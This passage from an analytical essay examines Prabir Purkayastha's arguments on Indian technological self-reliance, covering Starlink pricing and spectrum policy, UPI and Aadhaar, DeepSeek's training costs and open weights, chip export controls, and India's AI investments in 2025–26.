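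Price is the main obstacle to Starlink's adoption in India. A Starlink kit costs about $400 and the service around $120 a month in the United States, while home broadband from Jio or Airtel starts at $5 to $7, according to Outlook Business' *Spectrum Showdown*. The brokerage JM Financial expected Indian plans to start at $20 to $25 and later fall to $10. TRAI has suggested subsidising terminals in poorly served areas. A subsidy would help the households with the fewest alternatives, but it would also use public money to make them dependent on a foreign network.

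Rao and colleagues would rather put the money into Digital Bharat Nidhi, a government fund that pays for telecom links in neglected areas. They would let India use Starlink alongside rival services for disaster relief, but discourage ordinary households from subscribing. This is a sensible way to limit dependence, but families without access to fibre would have to wait for it, and the paper's recommendations set no date for its arrival.

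In *Stop Starlink Deal*, the Politburo of the Communist Party of India (Marxist) goes further than Purkayastha, who would let companies bid for satellite spectrum. It wants the government to reserve the spectrum for strategic uses such as defence and the work of ISRO, the Indian space agency. The Politburo also cites the court's auction rule, but there would be nothing to auction if private companies could not use the spectrum. Its proposal would keep a remote clinic off Starlink without offering it another connection.

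Purkayastha does not propose a public satellite service in the column either, and he mentions BSNL only as a distant competitor. The nearest he comes to a public alternative is his history of telecom in *Knowledge as Commons*, which amounts to an argument for a public operator that learns to make equipment as well as run it. BSNL has since done some of this. In September 2025 it launched a nationwide 4G network built with Indian technology, including radio equipment from Tejas Networks and core software from the state laboratory C-DOT. Jio had launched its 4G service nine years earlier, and many BSNL customers left during the long wait for a self-reliant network.

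Purkayastha writes that commercial use of spectrum should always require an auction. Under that rule, state-owned BSNL, which sells phone service commercially, would have to bid against Jio, which has far more money. The 2023 Act lets BSNL receive spectrum without bidding. A defender of public telecom would probably want to exempt BSNL, but then the case for auctions would depend on who the operator is as well as on how it uses the spectrum.

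### Public systems with private parts

The column on Starlink does not cover digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange, but its test of who can switch the service off can also be applied to them. UPI, which moves money instantly between bank accounts, does fairly well on this test. The National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit company owned by banks, runs the central system, so no American company could shut it down. But most people reach it through PhonePe, which Walmart controls, or Google Pay, and these two apps have handled about four-fifths of payments in recent years. If Google withdrew, the disruption would be serious for a while, but its users could install another app and keep their bank accounts.

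UPI does less well on Purkayastha's test of whether data serves the public good, because the apps still collect valuable records of who pays whom. A public payment system can be secure against foreign shutdown and still help two private companies grow very large.

The state owns Aadhaar, India's national identity system, though the agency that runs it bought its first biometric matching software from foreign suppliers. Purkayastha's complaint about Ambani in the DNA India column touched on identity systems, and Ambani's company Jio used Aadhaar to sign up customers quickly when it entered the market. State ownership of the database did not keep its benefits in public hands, and it does not protect people from the government surveillance that worries Purkayastha in his privacy columns.

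Net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all internet traffic alike, limits private companies' power without changing who owns them. Purkayastha's Free Software Movement of India opposed Facebook's Free Basics, a scheme that gave phone users free access to a limited set of websites. India's telecom regulator, TRAI, banned such pricing in February 2016. Facebook had offered poor users free access, much as a subsidised Starlink terminal would, but the regulator judged that this gave the company too much control. A ban on favouring certain websites is easier to enforce than a ban on switching off a satellite, however, because the regulator can detect violations from within India.

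## What does he think India and the Global South should do about AI?

Purkayastha's fullest statement on AI is *DeepSeek's Deep Shock to the US AI Behemoths* (2025), a column about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models roughly matched the best American ones in the winter of 2024–25. He argued that a small firm had managed this through clever engineering, at a fraction of the usual cost, on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls. DeepSeek then published the models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and reports on its methods.

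The chip was the H800, a processor (GPU) that Nvidia made for China by slowing the links between chips while leaving most of their computing power alone. The links matter because AI companies train models on thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory, and divided the model into "experts", so that each token (a word or part of one) uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

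As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. By that estimate, training DeepSeek's model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighteenth of what it would have taken if every parameter were used for every token. Purkayastha is right that this required no new mathematics. Standard formulas predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for such a model, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million.

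### How cheap was it?

Purkayastha writes that DeepSeek spent under $6 million, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent of its rivals' costs. He also cites an estimate by the writer Jeffrey Emanuel that DeepSeek is "45x-50x more efficient". The two figures don't agree, since 3 to 5 percent of the cost would make DeepSeek only 20 to 33 times cheaper. Emanuel's figure may include the cost of running a model as well as training it, but Purkayastha uses it to answer a question about price.

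The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company multiplied 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It says this covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and trial runs. A newcomer would also have to find 2,048 H800s to rent, or buy them for tens of millions of dollars.

V3 is an ordinary language model, but Purkayastha thinks the important advance is in reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1. Training R1 and a precursor used 512 H800 GPUs for less than 12 days, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $300,000, on top of the cost of V3.

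Developers elsewhere have also warned against relying on a single cost figure. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, estimates in *Olmo 3* (2025) that its 32-billion-parameter model would cost $2.75 million to train at market rates for renting GPUs. But its engineers had to test settings before they could train properly, and one test used 1,024 GPUs for 36 hours.

V3 was still very cheap to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours, about 11 times as many, to train a comparable model on better chips. *LLMs4All* (2025) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $50–100 million, which would make V3's cost 6 to 11 percent of GPT-4's. But GPT-4 was nearly two years older, and training had since become cheaper for everyone. In the same month as Purkayastha's column, NITI Aayog (2025), the Indian government's think tank, repeated the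 $5.6 million figure with the caution "if these claims hold true".

### Build or use?

Purkayastha cites DeepSeek in an Indian dispute over whether the country should build its own foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the Aadhaar project, had argued that India should use such models and leave others to build them. Purkayastha objects that this would cede "the tech baton completely to the US".

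At a Meta event in Bengaluru in October 2024, Nilekani said that India's goal should not be "one more LLM", or large language model, since the big companies in Silicon Valley could spend the billions. Indians could use those companies' models to create synthetic data and quickly train small models of their own. He later said that if India had $50 billion, it should spend it on computing and an AI cloud. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, replied that Nilekani was wrong to push Indians to ignore the skills of training models, and that India should both train models and build on existing ones.

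In June 2023, an investor asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, what three Indian engineers with $10 million could build. Altman said that competing with his company on foundation models was "totally hopeless", but that it was their job to try anyway. Purkayastha misdates the remark to 2024. DeepSeek shows that a company outside the United States can catch up, but it is a poor test of whether $10 million is enough, because a hedge fund backed it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

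Purkayastha says less about what India should do than his criticism of Nilekani suggests. His clearest advice came earlier, in *Chip War v2* (Purkayastha, 2022), where he called for "true self-reliance" in place of the "fake self-reliance" of local manufacture under the government's Make in India programme. In the DeepSeek column, he doesn't propose a budget for an Indian model or say whether a company or a state laboratory should train it. His argument implies that India should build one, and perhaps that it should publish the result, but he doesn't recommend either in the column.

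Purkayastha believes that engineers learn by building, which is a better reason for India to train models than DeepSeek's low price. Indian engineers who trained a model slightly worse than a free Chinese one would still have learned how to train one. Under Nilekani's plan, engineers would learn some of the same skills on small models, so he and Purkayastha disagree partly about scale.

### What became of his predictions

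Purkayastha expected a major correction in Nvidia's share price and thought it had already begun. Nvidia had just lost $589 billion in market value in one day, according to Project Syndicate's *Why Does DeepSeek Matter?* (2025). Purkayastha mistakenly gave the loss as "$600 million". The company soon recovered. It had been worth about $3.5 trillion before the fall, and a press report that Parekh quotes in the newsletter *AI* valued it at $5.1 trillion in 2026.

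Nvidia could still crash. Sinha argued in *AI Bubble* (2025), an essay for the same party weekly, that the American boom rests on debt and circular deals. For example, Nvidia committed up to $100 billion to OpenAI, which committed to buying millions of Nvidia's chips, according to Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026). But that kind of crash would happen because customers couldn't pay, whereas Purkayastha expected them to need less computing power.

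He also asked whether the industry still needed huge data centres. He concluded that DeepSeek had "deep-sixed the concept that bigger is better" and reduced the threat of a rapid rise in US emissions. But companies went on to build more data centres. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, compared with about $410 billion the year before. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a projection that data centres will need over $1.4 trillion in 2030 alone.

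Cheaper models did not reduce demand for computing, because people use them more. Reasoning models also need more computing because they work through a problem at length before they answer. And a rich company can use DeepSeek's methods to train a larger model. Purkayastha compared the moment to the personal computer replacing IBM's room-sized machines, but people bought far more computing power after that change, and much of it later moved back into large data centers.

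His prediction of more entrants has proved more accurate. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) treats both DeepSeek and Kimi, a model series from the Chinese company Moonshot, as competitive at the frontier. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an independent index in December 2026. The best open-weight models now trail the leading American models by some months. But they are Chinese, and no company elsewhere in the Global South has come as close.

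Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies learned from American models. Business Standard's *Latest Updates on Artificial intelligence* reported that in September 2026 US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and others of large-scale distillation since 2024. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an American official who called distillation the main reason the gap with American models had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If they are right, cheap models are good partly because they learned from expensive ones. India could still catch up cheaply this way, but overtaking would be harder.

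### Do chip sanctions fail?

Purkayastha's claim that "technology sanctions don't work" is harder to judge, partly because he has been more careful elsewhere. In 2022 he wrote that sanctions could at best slow China down. A year later, in *Tech Denial Regimes Won't Work Against India or China*, a column for his own site, NewsClick, he called the Dutch company ASML a "trump card" for the United States and its allies, because only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

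That leverage still matters, because China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation while Taiwan's TSMC has moved to 3 nanometres and beyond, according to the Takshashila brief on GPUs. But the brief concludes that denying China advanced chips has only partly held back its AI. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to the report that Parekh quotes. It has shrunk the processor dies in its newest AI chip, probably because SMIC's process produces too many defective large ones, according to Epoch AI.

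DeepSeek's early success doesn't show that China could do without American chips, because V3 ran on Nvidia hardware that the United States allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023. Chinese institutions were still buying restricted equipment in late 2025, according to procurement documents in C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). One state academy had awarded a contract for just four Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200, which makes it harder to tell whether China can manage without American chips. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the export controls should remain because Huawei can't catch up.

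As a precedent, Purkayastha cites India, which kept developing nuclear and space technology despite the sanctions that followed its 1974 nuclear test. Arindam Goswami, who studied such cases in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), thinks denial works when the countries imposing it control most of the supply chain and keep their allies together. In a companion post for Takshashila Institution (2026), he cites the barrier around uranium enrichment that followed the same test as a near-total success. *Heads you win, tails I lose*, published by India's World, attributes India's resilience partly to skills gained from earlier foreign collaboration.

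Purkayastha concedes that India failed in one field, chipmaking, the one that matters most for AI. He blames a 1989 fire at the state-owned Semiconductor Complex in Mohali and the government's belief afterwards that it could always buy chips abroad.

### What open weights leave out

An Indian hospital that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines doesn't have to worry, as a Starlink customer does, that a company abroad will cut off its access. This is probably the best thing DeepSeek offers by Purkayastha's own standards. But he goes too far when he writes that the models are in the public domain and that others can reproduce them. DeepSeek released them under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and share a work but leaves the copyright with its owner. It also withheld the training data, so users can't rebuild the models or check what went into them. *Brief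 analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that the models are therefore not truly open source.

The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3's data and code as well as its weights. That makes Olmo 3 a better example of a knowledge commons than DeepSeek, though it is much smaller. Companies can also stop publishing weights. Alibaba, which had released many open models, launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without its weights. A country that had built its public services on earlier Qwen models could keep using them but would have to find its next model elsewhere.

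### How near is human-level AI?

Purkayastha has written little about AI's risks. In the DeepSeek column, he briefly doubts that artificial general intelligence, the machine counterpart of biological intelligence, is as close as Altman "and his AI tribes" believe. He sees chatbots as better versions of Google search. He argues that developers can't stretch them much further to produce new insights because they have already taken in nearly everything on the internet. He thinks the real advance is in reasoning models, which improve through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers.

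AI's mathematical results of 2026 support his view of reasoning models. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of exactly how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large grids of numbers grows with their size, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). In December, Anthropic published a paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. Both results are new insights. But chatbots now run on reasoning models too, so his contrast between the two no longer holds. The proofs don't settle when human-level AI will arrive, because computers can't check most human work the way they can check a proof, but they make his doubt less persuasive than it was in early 2025.

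He does not seem to have returned to the subject. *Trump's trade war* (Purkayastha, 2025), a column from that November, is about rare earths and supply chains. He appears to have published nothing on AI safety, AI and jobs, or the AI summit that India hosted in Delhi in February 2026.

Bappa Sinha, who wrote the essay on the AI bubble, has said more on the subject, but his views are not necessarily Purkayastha's. In *The fear of AI is overblown*, he dismissed the danger of a rogue superintelligence in 2023 and called the models of the time elaborate curve-fitting. He worried more about automated systems that deny people insurance, medical care or welfare. By late 2025 he was calling AI "a transformational technology".

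### India's course

The Indian government has followed parts of both Nilekani's advice and Purkayastha's. Its IndiaAI mission set aside about 50 billion rupees, or $584 million, to subsidise GPUs for Indian users, according to *Towards AI sovereignty* (Vipra, 2025). Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company with access to this subsidised computing, presented its own language models at the Delhi summit.

The first batch of subsidised GPUs contained 18,000, almost nine times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Many users have to share them, but the comparison suggests that India lacks more than chips. Vipra argues that the GPUs would be more useful if the government also invested properly in AI education. She praises its plan to modernise the state chip laboratory, the successor to the complex that burned in Mohali. But India can't yet design or make advanced GPUs, and foreign companies have been reluctant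 to transfer the technology.

Far more money is going into foreign-owned data centres. Google plans to invest about $15 billion in India, Microsoft $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion, according to Counterview (2026). Together that is more than a hundred times the GPU subsidy, though spread over several years. The 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers from Indian data centres. Prasanna, Priya and Jahnavi (2026) object in *The cost of India's AI data centre boom* that such centres use huge amounts of power, water and land and create few jobs. Saha (2026) reports in *India's AI dreams turning into data centre reality* that Indian investors have also preferred data centres to chips and models, which capture most of the value.

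Purkayastha has not commented on the tax holiday, but the distinction he drew in 2022 between local manufacture and real self-reliance is an argument against it. Indian engineers may learn about power and cooling from an American data centre in Andhra Pradesh, but they won't learn much about designing chips or training models. The owner could also still suspend a customer's service, as Microsoft did with Nayara, even though the data centre is in India.

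### Which countries could follow?

In the NewsClick column, Purkayastha limits his claim to "countries as large as India or China", which have the people and money to develop technology once they decide to. Brazil and Indonesia, with more than 200 million people each, might manage some version of this, but most of the Global South could not. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, reports that only 23 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94 percent in rich ones. It also cites a forecast that governments will put $1.3 trillion into "sovereign AI" by 2030, a scale of spending that poor countries can't afford.

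Danish therefore concentrates on skills and rules. He wants each country to combine general AI laws with stricter ones for high-impact industries, and to revise them as it learns what works. These measures would help a government deal with AI systems it cannot build, but the country would still depend on whoever builds them.

Rafael Grohmann, a media scholar who studies Latin America, is suspicious of the word "sovereignty". In an interview with the AI Now Institute, he traces digital sovereignty to the anti-imperialist economics of the 1970s and says it has come back without that politics, as a contest between states and big technology companies. He has criticised companies that sell "sovereignty" as a service. A government can buy a local cloud from an American company and call it sovereign while the company still runs the software. Grohmann would rather ask who holds power and who benefits,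 and he looks to workers' organisations and cooperatives for alternatives.

Nilekani's advice may be more useful to a small country than Purkayastha's. A university in Malawi could adapt an open-weight model to Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. It would learn something about how models work and have a copy that nobody could withdraw. It would still need imported chips, reliable electricity and a company in China or the United States willing to keep publishing weights.
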